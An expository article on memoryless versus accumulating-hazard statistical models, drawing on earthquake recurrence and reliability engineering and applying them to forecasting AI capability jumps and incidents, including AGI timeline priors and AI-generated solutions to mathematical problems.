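# Memoryless and accumulating-hazard models for forecasting AI capability jumps and failures

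## What it means for a hazard to be memoryless or to accumulate

Memoryless and accumulating-hazard models are two families of statistical models for events that come at irregular times. Engineers fit them to machine failures and seismologists to large earthquakes. Anyone who forecasts sudden gains in AI capability, or major incidents in which AI systems do harm, also has to choose between them. In a memoryless model, the chance of an event next month does not depend on how long ago the last one was. Two years without a major incident would not make one overdue, and an incident would not make the next one less likely. An accumulating-hazard model assumes that some kind of pressure builds during quiet years and is released by an event, so an incident would be overdue after those two years and less likely for a while once one had happened.

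In *The waiting-time paradox and the recurrence of earthquakes*, Dascher-Cousineau and Oskin (2025) call a stretch of fault "overdue" when more time has passed since its last earthquake than the average interval there. Being overdue is relevant to next year's risk only if the fault behaves somewhat like a subway line. *Statistical Features of Earthquake Temporal Occurrence* makes this comparison, noting that a passenger who has waited a long time can be confident that the train is getting closer. That confidence depends on trains following a timetable, which many recurring events don't have.

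### Hazard rate and survival function

Let $T$ be the waiting time from one event to the next. The survival function $S(t)$ is the probability that no event has happened by time $t$. The hazard rate $h(t)$ is the probability per unit of time that an event happens at time $t$, given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard of 0.05 per year means a chance of just under 5% over one year.

Either function determines the other. Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, a chapter of his Princeton lecture notes, gets from one to the other in two steps. If $f(t)$ is the probability density of the waiting time, then conditioning on survival to $t$ gives $h(t) = f(t)/S(t)$. Since $f$ is the speed at which $S$ falls, the right-hand side equals $-\frac{d}{dt}\log S(t)$. Integrating from 0, where $S(0)=1$, gives

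$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right).$$

The integral is the cumulative hazard, the running total of risk since the last event. After $s$ years without an event, the chance of one within the next year is therefore $1-\exp\left(-\int_s^{s+1}h(u)\,du\right)$. All the one-year figures below use this formula.

Now let the hazard be a constant, $\lambda$. The survival function becomes $e^{-\lambda t}$, which means that waiting times follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/\lambda$. The memoryless property takes two lines:

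$$P(T>s+t \mid T>s) = \frac{S(s+t)}{S(s)} = \frac{e^{-\lambda(s+t)}}{e^{-\lambda s}}$$

$$= e^{-\lambda t} = P(T>t).$$

The quiet time $s$ has cancelled. Sornette and Knopoff show in *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake* that this happens for no continuous distribution other than the exponential, so a forecaster who picks a different distribution of intervals has assumed some kind of memory. A long silence eventually shortens the expected remaining wait if very long intervals are rarer than under the exponential, and lengthens it if they are more common. With some distributions, such as the lognormal, a popular choice for earthquakes, the expected wait shrinks early in the silence and grows later.

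Memoryless processes still produce long gaps between events. With a mean interval of 20 years, 37% of intervals last more than 20 years and 22% last more than 30. If earthquakes were memoryless, the average fault would also look overdue more often than people expect, because a random date is more likely to fall in a long interval than a short one. Dascher-Cousineau and Oskin point out that in a memoryless process, the interval containing a random date is on average twice the mean length. With a 20-year mean, that is an average of 20 years since the last event and 20 years until the next.

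This gives a yardstick for a figure like the one in Live Science's *Almost half of California's faults — including San Andreas — are overdue for earthquakes*. About 45% of the Californian faults in the study it covers were past their mean interval, against under 20% in each of four other regions. At any given moment 37% of independent memoryless faults would be past theirs. So the Californian share is not far from what no memory at all would produce, and it would be a mistake to read it as a measure of pent-up risk. (Neighbouring faults are not independent, so it does not establish memorylessness either.)

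### Four processes with a 20-year mean

The table compares four processes that each produce one event every 20 years on average. In the changing-rate row, both figures are for the same calendar year, year 31 of a 40-year period.

| Process | Chance of an event in the next year, just after an event | Same, after 30 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-rate Poisson | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Changing-rate Poisson | 6.9% | 6.9% |
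| Renewal with rising hazard | 0.2% | 11.3% |
| Clustering | 29% | 2.5% |

The memoryless model is a constant-rate Poisson process, with a hazard of 0.05 a year at all times. The number of events in any fixed period follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the process its name.

In a changing-rate Poisson process, the rate changes with calendar time or use but does not depend on past events. For example, a rate that starts at 0.01 a year and rises by 0.002 every year reaches 0.09 after 40 years. The expected number of events over the 40 years is two, an average of one per 20 years. At year 30, the chance of at least one event in the coming year is 6.9%, whether the last event happened yesterday or at the start.

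A renewal process restarts its clock at every event. As Werner, Ide and Sornette (2009), in *Earthquake Forecasting Based on Data Assimilation*, put it, the time of the next event depends solely on the time of the last one. The example in the table has a hazard that starts at zero and grows in a straight line, $h(t)=\pi t/800$, where the constant makes the mean come out at 20 years. Just after an event the next year is almost safe. After 30 quiet years the expected remaining wait has shrunk from 20 years to about seven. This is accumulating hazard. (Restarting the clock does not by itself make a hazard accumulate: a renewal process can have a flat hazard, in which case it is the constant-rate Poisson process, or a falling one.)

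*Fault based recurrence models and occurrence probabilities of large earthquakes (2025)* compares a constant-rate model with a renewal model for earthquakes of magnitude 6 and above in the Corinth Rift in Greece. The renewal model uses the Brownian passage time distribution, a standard choice for faults. On the Kapareli segment, the constant rate is 0.0024 a year, or about one event in 417 years, while the renewal hazard is still close to zero because the segment is early in its cycle. On the Marathias segment, the renewal hazard is slightly higher than the constant rate. The same records can therefore lead to quite different conclusions about where the hazard is high, depending on whether the model assumes memory.

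Clustering runs the other way: an event temporarily raises the chance of more. The usual model is the Hawkes process, which Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, review, and its hazard at time $t$ is

$$\lambda + \sum_{T_i<t} \alpha e^{-\beta (t-T_i)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a background rate, and each past event, at time $T_i$, adds a jump $\alpha$ that fades at rate $\beta$. The branching ratio, $\alpha/\beta$, is the average number of further events that one event triggers directly. In the table's example the background rate is 0.025 a year, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 1. Background events come every 40 years on average. Each triggers an average of half an event directly, and one in total once the follow-on events have triggered their own, so there are two events per 40 years. In the year after an isolated event, the chance of another is 29%. After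 30 quiet years the jump has almost entirely faded, and the expected wait is 40 years. *A Prospect of Earthquake Prediction Research* (Ogata, 2013) describes a model of this type for aftershocks, in which the extra hazard fades as a power of the elapsed time, more slowly than in the example.

The aperiodicity of a series, which is the standard deviation of its intervals divided by their mean, gives a rough first sorting of these patterns. It is 0 for a perfect clock and 1 for a memoryless process. Researchers usually read values below 1 as a sign of regular recurrence and values above 1 as a sign of clustering, as Ghazoui, Grasso and colleagues (2026) do in *Occurrence of major earthquakes is as stochastic as smaller ones*. The rising-hazard example has an aperiodicity of 0.52. A drifting rate can also raise aperiodicity above 1 by mixing long early intervals with short late ones, so a high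 value does not prove that events trigger each other.

The same reasoning applies at any timescale, provided that all the time constants scale in proportion. If events come every sixteen months on average instead of every twenty years, two quiet years are equivalent to thirty, and the next 24 days are equivalent to the next year.

### A rising trend is not accumulation

Someone who says "the risk of a major AI incident is going up" may mean that developers are training systems with more compute, more people are using them, and people are giving them more consequential work. The speaker could also mean that the risk is higher because a long time has passed since the last incident. Only the claim about elapsed time describes accumulation in the sense used here. Growth in compute or users, however steep, gives a changing-rate Poisson process.

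A formula that Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, takes from earlier reliability research keeps the two claims apart. It writes the hazard as

$$\exp\big(\beta_0 + \beta_1\, g_1(\text{calendar time}) + \beta_2\, g_2(\text{time since the last event})\big).$$

The analyst chooses the functions $g_1$ and $g_2$. Setting $\beta_2$ to zero leaves a pure trend, setting $\beta_1$ to zero leaves a renewal process, and setting both to zero leaves the memoryless model. Both can also be non-zero, as in Lindqvist's example of a tractor whose owner replaces the engine whenever it fails but never maintains the rest. Each new engine starts at age zero, but the ageing tractor wears engines out faster and faster.

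A trend and accumulation differ in the hazard just after an event. Return to the changing-rate example and suppose that an event occurred at the start of the 40 years and nothing has happened since. The one-year chance climbs from 1.1% to 6.9% over 30 years without an event, just as it might if the hazard were accumulating. If a second event then occurs, the chance for the following year is still 6.9% under the trend, whereas in the renewal example it falls from 11.3% to 0.2%. Before that second event, the forecaster could not tell a trend from accumulation, however long the silence, because calendar time and time since the last event had increased together from the start. Repeated events make it possible to distinguish the two.

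Reliability engineers express the same difference in terms of repair. *G1-Renewal Process as Repairable System Model* (2010) explains that a renewal process assumes repair restores a failed system to "good-as-new" condition, while a changing-rate Poisson process assumes repair leaves it "same-as-old". Most real repairs fall between these two. Lindqvist describes models that represent such partial repairs with a "virtual age", which a repair reduces without resetting it to zero. In the renewal example, a repair that cut the age from 30 years to 15 would leave a 5.9% chance for the next year. Similarly, an AI developer who fixes one fault after an incident has changed the hazard, but probably has not returned the whole system to the start of its cycle.

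### Silence as evidence about the rate

The proof of memorylessness took $\lambda$ as known. Forecasters have to estimate it, so a quiet spell lowers their forecast of the chance of an event rather than making one "overdue". Suppose three completed intervals add up to 60 years, which suggests a mean of 20 years. If another 30 years pass with no event, there are 90 years of observation for the same three intervals. The estimated mean rises to 30 years, and the estimated chance of an event in the next year drops from 4.9% to 3.3%. Sornette and Knopoff point out that the exponential model is memoryless only for someone who knows its rate in advance.

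*Overdue?* (Vasquez, 2021) reports that evidence from trenches suggests California's three main faults should together produce three or four major earthquakes a century, yet the last was in 1918. Under a memoryless model with that rate, the probability of a century without one is only 2% to 5%. David Jackson, a geophysicist at the University of California, Los Angeles, suspects that the estimated rate is wrong, rather than the memoryless model, because some of the ground displacements in the trenches may have had other causes. If the true rate is one earthquake every 75 to 100 years, the probability rises to between 26% and 37%. Other seismologists dispute his reading of the record. But an improbably long gap is evidence against every assumption in the calculation, including the estimated rate, which is often the weakest.

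Hidden differences between systems can also look like memory. Lindqvist retells Frank Proschan's 1963 analysis of air-conditioner failures on 17 Boeing 720 aircraft. The intervals between failures on each plane fitted a constant hazard, but the pooled intervals showed a hazard that fell with time since the last failure, because the failure-prone planes supplied most of the short intervals and the reliable planes most of the long ones. Separating such differences from real memory requires repeated events on each of several systems. Lindqvist writes that it is not really possible for a single process.

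### Why earthquakes are the comparison

The physical case for an accumulating hazard looks strongest for earthquakes. Plates move steadily, stress builds on the faults between them, and a large earthquake releases it. The geologist G. K. Gilbert argued in 1884 that one large earthquake should make another less likely soon afterward, and in 1910 Harry Reid proposed that measurements of strain could roughly date a future one. Reid left that proposal out when he restated his theory in 1911. Rong, Jackson and Kagan (2003), in *Seismic gaps and earthquakes*, accept that earthquakes release accumulated strain but deny that regular timing follows from it. Kagan and Jackson (1991), in *Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, observe that plate motion determines only the long-run average rate of slip. A fault can meet that average with evenly spaced earthquakes or with bursts and long pauses, and earthquakes on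 nearby faults can add or remove stress at any time. Someone who argues that AI progress is building up behind a barrier would likewise have to show how the buildup predicts when the barrier will give way.

In 1979 the seismologist William McCann and colleagues sorted 125 zones around the Pacific Rim into categories of earthquake potential, largely by the time since the last large earthquake. In 1991 Stuart Nishenko published probabilities for specified earthquakes in an updated set of zones. The Pacific Rim as a whole has enough large earthquakes to test ideas of this kind, unlike a single region such as California. The earthquakes of the following years did not fit either forecast.

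## Defining the event, choosing the clock and fitting a memoryless baseline

Nishenko attached his probabilities to specified earthquakes, and anyone forecasting AI also has to define in advance what would count as the event. The forecaster next chooses the clock for measuring waiting times, and then estimates a rate. The memoryless model is a good baseline because the rate is its only parameter. A model with memory has more to estimate, and it should beat the baseline before anyone relies on it.

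### What counts as an event

The Erdős problems, a collection of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, show how much a count of events can depend on how an event is defined. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists the problems on a public website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" on the site between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of those changes only recorded proofs that were already years old. In December 2025 two AI enthusiasts posted what they believed was the first solution of an Erdős problem by a language model working on its own. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in 1977. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported the results of running an AI system on 700 problems marked open, which were new solutions to four and forgotten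 solutions to nine more. The run produced 13 events if every change of status counts, but only four if an event has to be a new proof.

The size threshold can matter as much. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The release therefore contains 372 events if any progress counts, about 335 if special cases count, and about 234 if only full solutions do. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the papers over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). So the definition also needs a rule for results that later fail. A forecaster could wait six months before counting a result, or count only results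 with a complete computer-checked proof, which 42% had.

The analyst should settle all of this before looking at the dates. Several thresholds are usually reasonable for a record of events, and one of them may show even spacing or a striking gap by chance. If a test for memory gives a false alarm 5% of the time, an analyst who tries five thresholds and reports the most interesting one can have a false-alarm rate as high as 25%. The memoryless model can be used with any of these thresholds, provided an event's size doesn't depend on when it comes. For example, if memoryless events arrive at four a year and one in ten is large, the large ones are also memoryless, with a rate of 0.4 a year. The forecaster can therefore choose the threshold based on what they care about. AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, measures technological jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate,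 so an analyst could set a minimum of ten years before seeing any dates.

If someone starts a list of incidents because one has just happened, that incident should not count towards the rate. If the list covers five years and has three incidents, leaving that one out lowers the estimate from 0.6 to 0.4 incidents a year.

Success rates also need a denominator. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced new results on ten problems, and Willison (2026) remarked that OpenAI had not said how many others it had tried without success. A DeepMind team had reported in May that its agent solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it tried. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI said that it gave the model about 4,000 problems for the October release, so the 372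 are about 9.3% of those tried. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had a 45% rate. The rate depends heavily on which problems are chosen, so the difference is weak evidence of a decline in ability.

### Choosing the clock

A rate is a number of events per unit of something, and the unit need not be a year. For harm caused by a deployed system, a measure of exposure such as tasks run or miles driven is often more sensible. For capability jumps, the unit might be training compute or research effort.

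There is a mathematical reason why the choice matters. Suppose events follow a changing-rate Poisson process with rate $\lambda(t)$ at calendar time $t$, and let

$$\Lambda(t)=\int_0^t \lambda(u)\,du$$

be the number of events expected by time $t$. The probability of no event between times $s$ and $t$ is $e^{-(\Lambda(t)-\Lambda(s))}$. Now measure time by $\Lambda$ instead of by the calendar. A stretch of length $\tau$ on this new clock passes without an event with probability $e^{-\tau}$, which is the survival function of a memoryless process with a rate of one. Every changing-rate Poisson process becomes constant-rate in this way when accumulated expected events are the clock. Statisticians call this time rescaling.

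In the earlier changing-rate example, the rate was $0.01+0.002t$ a year, so $\Lambda(t)=0.01t+0.001t^2$. The first unit of rescaled time takes 27 calendar years and the second takes 13. The event rate therefore rises in calendar time but stays constant in rescaled time.

Measuring time with the wrong clock can make a memoryless process seem to have memory. Suppose a developer releases one major model every January, and each release has a 10% chance of being a capability jump, whatever came before. After a jump, the calendar hazard is zero until the next January. That resembles accumulation, but a forecaster who counts releases instead of months finds a 10% chance at every release. Uneven use produces the opposite illusion, that one event makes another more likely soon after. If a company runs an AI system mostly at the end of each quarter, failures will bunch in those weeks even though every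 task is equally risky.

An analyst with enough freedom in choosing $\Lambda$ can make almost any record look memoryless, so the clock should come from data other than the event dates, such as logged tasks or estimates of training compute. Forecasting for a calendar date then requires forecasting the clock as well. For example, someone who knows the failure rate per task still has to predict how many tasks people will run next year.

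### Estimating the rate

Suppose $n$ events happen in a period of length $T$, fixed beforehand and measured on the chosen clock. The estimate of the rate $\lambda$ is $n/T$, and the chance of at least one event in a further time $t$ is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$.

With few events the estimate is very uncertain. An exact 95% interval comes from asking which rates are compatible with the count. Its upper end is the rate at which a count of $n$ or fewer would have had only a 2.5% chance. Its lower end is the rate at which a count of $n$ or more would have had only a 2.5% chance. In terms of the chi-squared distribution, which any statistics package provides, the two ends are

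$$\frac{\chi^2_{0.025}(2n)}{2T}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\chi^2_{0.975}(2n+2)}{2T},$$

where the subscript gives the percentile and the bracket gives the degrees of freedom.

| Events in five years | Estimated rate per year | 95% interval for the rate | Chance of at least one event next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.005 to 1.11 | 18% (0.5% to 67%) |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.22 to 2.05 | 55% (20% to 87%) |
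| 10 | 2.0 | 0.96 to 3.68 | 86% (62% to 97%) |

With four events in five years, an event next year could be anything from fairly unlikely to nearly certain. A hundred events would narrow the interval for the rate to between 81% and 122% of the estimate. These figures hold only if the process is memoryless. If one event triggers others, or several share a cause, the true uncertainty is larger.

When no event has happened, the estimated rate $n/T$ is zero, which is hardly a believable forecast. The usual remedy is to report an upper limit on the rate. The probability of no event in time $T$ is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and setting this equal to 5% gives $\lambda = \ln 20/T$, or about $3/T$. Five years without an event is weak evidence of a low rate, because the 95% upper limit is still 0.6 a year, which would mean a 45% chance of an event in the next year. A million tasks without a failure puts the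 limit at about three failures per million tasks. That is reassuring for a small company, but for one that runs a billion tasks a year it allows about 3,000 failures annually.

### An event that has never happened

The limit gives the highest rate that the silence leaves plausible. A forecaster who has to name a single probability needs a starting belief about the rate as well, and the gamma distribution is convenient for this. Its density is proportional to $\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$, which amounts to beginning with $a$ imaginary events in $b$ imaginary years. After $n$ real events in $T$ real years, the mean estimate of the rate is $(a+n)/(b+T)$, and the chance of at least one event in the next $t$ years is

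$$1-\left(\frac{b+T}{b+T+t}\right)^{a+n}.$$

With no events and $a=1$, this reduces to $t/(b+T+t)$. After the same five years without an event, the chance of one next year is 1 in 6, or 17%, if $b$ is close to zero, so that every rate starts out equally plausible. It is 3.8% if $b$ is 20 and 0.3% if $b$ is 300. When an event has no track record, most of the forecast comes from the prior, so forecasters should say where their prior came from.

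Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, works through this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. Davidson starts with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year since the field began in 1956 as a trial with an unknown but constant chance of success, and initially assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely. After 64 failures up to 2020, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%, although nothing about AI research has changed.

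Davidson's remedy keeps the updating and replaces the starting belief. If the first trial succeeds with probability $1/N$, and the prior carries the weight of $v$ "virtual successes", then after $n$ failures the chance for the next trial is

$$\frac{1}{N+n/v}.$$

Davidson uses a beta distribution, the counterpart of the gamma for separate trials. A gamma prior with $a=v$ and $b=vN$ has the same mean as Davidson's beta after $n$ years without AGI. With the central estimate of $N=300$ and one virtual success, 64 years without AGI lower the annual chance from 1/300 to 1/364. The gamma formula gives a chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 of $16/(300+64+16)$, or 4.2%, which matches Davidson's figure.

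So six decades of failure reduce the annual chance by less than a fifth. The failures were not very surprising under a prior that implied a wait of centuries. Failures lower the estimate faster when the prior has fewer virtual successes. Starting from 1/100, fifty failures bring the estimate down to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, but only to 1/105 with ten. Davidson finds the first update much too large and the second much too small, and prefers a value between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

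The weak point is the 1/300. Davidson bases it on several reference classes. One is technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, for which estimates run from a lower bound of 1/3000 to an optimistic 1/50. The resulting range of 1/1000 to 1/100 gives a probability of 1.5% to 8.9% by 2036, and Davidson describes all the arguments behind the range as fairly weak.

The trial definition is a choice of clock. Besides calendar years, Davidson tries a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, and a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop one system. The chances of AGI by 2036 are:

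| A trial is | Low first-trial probability | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The doubling from 4% to 8% comes from the faster clock. Davidson sets the prior so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research, would get the same answer as on the calendar clock. Davidson estimates that AI research had been growing at about 11% a year, so each calendar year counts as roughly two and a half years at the long-run rate. In gamma terms, the 64 past years become 159 and the 16 future years become 40, and $40/(300+159+40)$ is 8%. The faster clock adds both past failures and future chances, and because the starting rate is so low, the added chances have the larger effect.

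The compute clock is more sensitive to assumptions. In one version, Davidson treats a doubling of researcher-years as equivalent to five doublings of compute. With the central prior, this gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the most expensive training run by then costs \$100 million, and 13% if it costs \$100 billion. The 15% in the table is higher still, partly because it includes some weight on starting the count much later than 1956. These figures are not current forecasts of AGI, because the framework deliberately excludes all evidence about how close AI systems have come, and that evidence has grown a great deal since 2021.

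One commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the framework, objects that there is no clear-cut "first trial" and that the chance of success on it is no guide to the chance on later trials. The gamma version avoids part of this objection because it has no separate trials. With $a=1$, the forecaster only has to choose $b$, the number of years within which the event would have had an even chance of happening. It still assumes a constant underlying chance. Davidson replies that the results depend much more on the inputs than on that assumption. In models where AGI requires several steps in sequence, the chance per trial starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, those models still agreed with the simpler one to within a factor of two, because they left the number of remaining steps uncertain. A forecaster with real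 evidence about the remaining steps would get a different answer and should not use a memoryless prior.

### Sources with different rates

The rate estimated with a gamma prior falls while no events occur, because the forecaster is learning about one unknown rate. The pooled rate for a group of sources also falls during such a period if their individual rates differ, as it did with Proschan's aircraft.

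Suppose half the AI systems in some group cause incidents at a rate of 0.5 a year and half at 0.05, each without memory. At the start the average hazard is 0.275 a year. After five years, 8% of the high-rate systems are still without an incident, against 78% of the low-rate ones. The average hazard among the systems with clean records is therefore

$$\frac{0.5\,e^{-2.5}+0.05\,e^{-0.25}}{e^{-2.5}+e^{-0.25}}\approx 0.093.$$

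The hazard among systems with clean records has fallen by two thirds because the risky systems have dropped out of that group, although no system has become safer. Pooling the first wait from each system gives an aperiodicity of 1.5, which would ordinarily suggest clustering.

If one of these systems has an incident just after five years without one, the probability that it belongs to the high-rate half rises from under 10% to 51%, and its estimated hazard triples, from 0.093 to 0.28 a year. The first incident would seem to have made a second more likely, but it has only provided evidence about which half the system belongs to.

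A mixture of memoryless sources always produces a hazard that falls with quiet time, so it can be mistaken for clustering but not for accumulation. Mixing sources can still hide accumulation, because the pooled hazard may stay flat if each source's hazard rises slowly during quiet time while the riskier sources drop out.

The problem arises when an analyst pools intervals measured on separate sources. If the forecast is for the next incident anywhere, and the sources are independent and all keep running, their combined events form a memoryless process whose rate is the sum of the individual rates. With one system of each kind, the combined rate is a constant 0.55 a year. A forecast for a single system should instead use that system's own rate, or at least the rate for its group.

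### Mathematical conjectures before and after October 2026

Mathematics provides an example of a memoryless baseline fitted to real data, followed by an abrupt change. In 2014, AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and resolved. It updated the list in 2020. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) describes the result.

Many of the conjectures were still open, and leaving them out would have made conjectures look quicker to resolve than they are. AI Impacts therefore used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which keeps each open problem in the calculation up to its present age. At every age $t_i$ at which a resolution occurs, the method compares the number resolved, $d_i$, with the number still open and under observation just before that age, $r_i$. The estimated survival function is the running product

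$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{r_i}\right).$$

In a hypothetical set of ten problems, mathematicians solve one when it is 10 years old, which leaves a survival estimate of 0.9. Three others are still open but only 30 years old, so they drop out of the calculation at that age. If mathematicians then solve one of the remaining six when it is 50 years old, the estimate becomes $0.9\times 5/6$, or 0.75.

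The curve for the real conjectures was close to an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, which Bergal summarises as about 100. A half-life of 100 years corresponds to a 0.69% chance of resolution each year, and one of 117 years to 0.59%. On this evidence, a conjecture that has been open for a century is as likely to be resolved in the next year as a new one. Davidson uses the 0.59% figure, as 1/170, for one of the reference classes behind the AGI prior, and considers that class the least informative of them.

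That is a little surprising, because conjectures differ in difficulty, and a mixture of easy and hard ones should show a falling hazard. Growth in the number of mathematicians may have offset this, or the way the list came about may have. Bergal warns that old conjectures are perhaps more likely to be remembered if they were solved, which would make the estimated rate too high. Some conjectures may also be notable because they stayed open for so long, which would bias the estimate downward. Very recent solutions are probably over-represented too, and the last hundred years of the curve are based on few data points.

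At the old rate of 0.69% a year, a list of 4,000 open problems would yield about 28 solutions a year, or 24 with the fitted half-life. OpenAI's October release had solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 234 of these were full solutions, which is the fairer number to compare with the old rate. At 0.69% a year, it would take almost nine years to get 234 solutions from such a list.

However, this compares conjectures that Wikipedia's editors thought worth mentioning with open problems that OpenAI gave to its model, and the two sets could be solved at very different rates. Bloom's site recorded 111 changes of status in 20 months from a list of fewer than 1,000 problems, or about 7% a year or more. Nearly all of these changes came before language models had begun to solve such problems on their own. At 7%, a list of 4,000 would produce 280 changes in a year. The annual comparison with famous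 conjectures therefore exaggerates how unusual the release was, although Bloom's figure includes old proofs that had only just been found.

The speed is better evidence that the rate changed. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech and colleagues put the average at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result. The results include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as most important. At the old rate, mathematicians would have solved three or four of those 500 in a year.

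None of this suggests that the hazard accumulates. If one shared hazard rose while problems stayed open and reset with each solution, the first result would have left it near zero, and hundreds more could not have followed at once. If each problem instead had its own rising hazard, older problems should have been solved more often than newer ones of similar difficulty, and the release figures don't show that pattern. The change came when a new solver worked through the whole list at a particular date, which fits a Poisson process with a changing rate.

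The 372 results are also not independent events, because they share a model and some depend on others. For example, the proof for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. One of the three withdrawn papers contained an invalid argument, and the other two were withdrawn because they depended on it. An exact Poisson interval around 372 would therefore be much too narrow for a forecast of the next release.

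A forecaster also should not apply the 9.3% rate unchanged to the remaining 3,600 or so problems. The first pass removed the problems that were easiest for this model, so a second pass by the same model would probably succeed less often, just as the systems with clean records had a lower average hazard. A stronger model would also change the rate.

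## Building a forecast in which hazard accumulates

A memoryless forecast needs only a rate, but if the hazard accumulates, the forecaster must also specify how fast it grows between events and how an event changes it. Seismologists base both on elastic rebound, the theory that Reid proposed after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906.

### From elastic rebound to a probability distribution

Deep below a fault such as the San Andreas in California, two plates slide past each other steadily. Nearer the surface, friction holds the fault shut, so the rock on either side bends and stress rises. When the stress exceeds the fault's strength, the two sides slip, the rock springs back, and stress starts to build again. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, describe one such stuck patch near the small town of Parkfield, about 25 km long and 5 km from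 top to bottom. They assumed that plate motion loads the patch by 2.8 cm a year and that each earthquake releases 60 cm of slip, which implies an earthquake about every 21 years.

Real faults are less punctual. Earthquakes on neighbouring faults add or remove stress, fluid pressure changes, and crushed rock in the fault slowly heals. Ellsworth, Matthews and colleagues (1999), in *A Physically-Based Earthquake Recurrence Model for Estimation of Long-Term Earthquake Probabilities*, add these disturbances to the steady load as a random walk. The state of the fault at time $t$ after an earthquake is

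$$Y(t) = vt + \delta W(t),$$

where $v$ is the loading rate, $W$ is standard Brownian motion (a random walk in continuous time) and $\delta$ sets the size of the disturbances. An earthquake happens when $Y$ first reaches a threshold $Y_f$, and $Y$ then returns to zero. The mean interval is $\mu = Y_f/v$, and the aperiodicity is $\alpha = \delta/\sqrt{Y_f v}$. Put another way, the disturbances over one mean interval have a standard deviation of $\alpha$ times the threshold.

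The waiting times follow the Brownian passage time distribution, with density

$$f(t)=\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{2\pi\alpha^2t^3}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\alpha^2\mu t}\right).$$

Its hazard is zero just after an event, rises to a peak and then declines slightly towards a constant level of $1/(2\mu\alpha^2)$. With an aperiodicity of 0.5, it passes the memoryless rate of $1/\mu$ about halfway through the mean interval and ends up at twice that rate. It levels off because, if a fault is still quiet after several mean intervals, disturbances have probably pushed it back from the threshold, and another quiet decade gives little information about how close it is. *Calculating Earthquake Probabilities for the SFBR*, a chapter of the United States Geological Survey's 2002 forecast for the San Francisco Bay region, compares the result to a delayed Poisson process, with almost no hazard for a while and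 a roughly constant hazard afterwards.

The hazard's final level is very sensitive to aperiodicity. It is 5.6 times the memoryless rate at an aperiodicity of 0.3, equal to that rate at 0.71, and half of it at 1. So a Brownian passage time model with an aperiodicity of 1 is not memoryless, although its intervals vary as much as those of a memoryless process.

The model can also include a known disturbance. If a nearby earthquake lowers the stress on a fault by 1 bar, and plate motion adds 0.1 bar a year, the fault has lost ten years of loading. The simplest correction treats the fault as ten years earlier in its cycle, but *A Brownian model for recurrent earthquakes* (Matthews, Ellsworth and Reasenberg, 2002) finds that the temporary effect on the hazard can be much larger than this correction implies, depending on when in the cycle the disturbance comes.

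Ellsworth and colleagues treat $Y$ as a formal quantity that also stands in for uneven stress and strength along the fault. They point out that strain around faults builds up much more smoothly than a random walk, so it would be a mistake to take $Y$ literally as stress. The physics therefore motivates the shape of the distribution, but the aperiodicity has to come from earthquake dates.

### Lognormal and Weibull alternatives

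Seismologists had used other distributions before this one, mostly because the mathematics was familiar. In the lognormal, the logarithm of the interval is normally distributed. The Weibull has a hazard proportional to a power of the elapsed time. The table gives the chance of an event in the next year when each distribution has a mean of 20 years and an aperiodicity of 0.5.

| Quiet years so far | Brownian passage time | Lognormal | Weibull | Memoryless |
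|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 9.7% | 8.0% | 4.9% |
| 40 | 10.7% | 10.6% | 16.2% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 10.5% | 7.9% | 38% | 4.9% |

The three models with memory roughly agree up to the mean interval. After a very long time without an event, the Weibull hazard keeps growing without limit, the lognormal hazard falls towards zero, and the Brownian hazard hardly changes. The 2002 forecast favoured the Brownian model over the lognormal partly on the grounds that a hazard falling towards zero on a loaded fault makes no geological sense.

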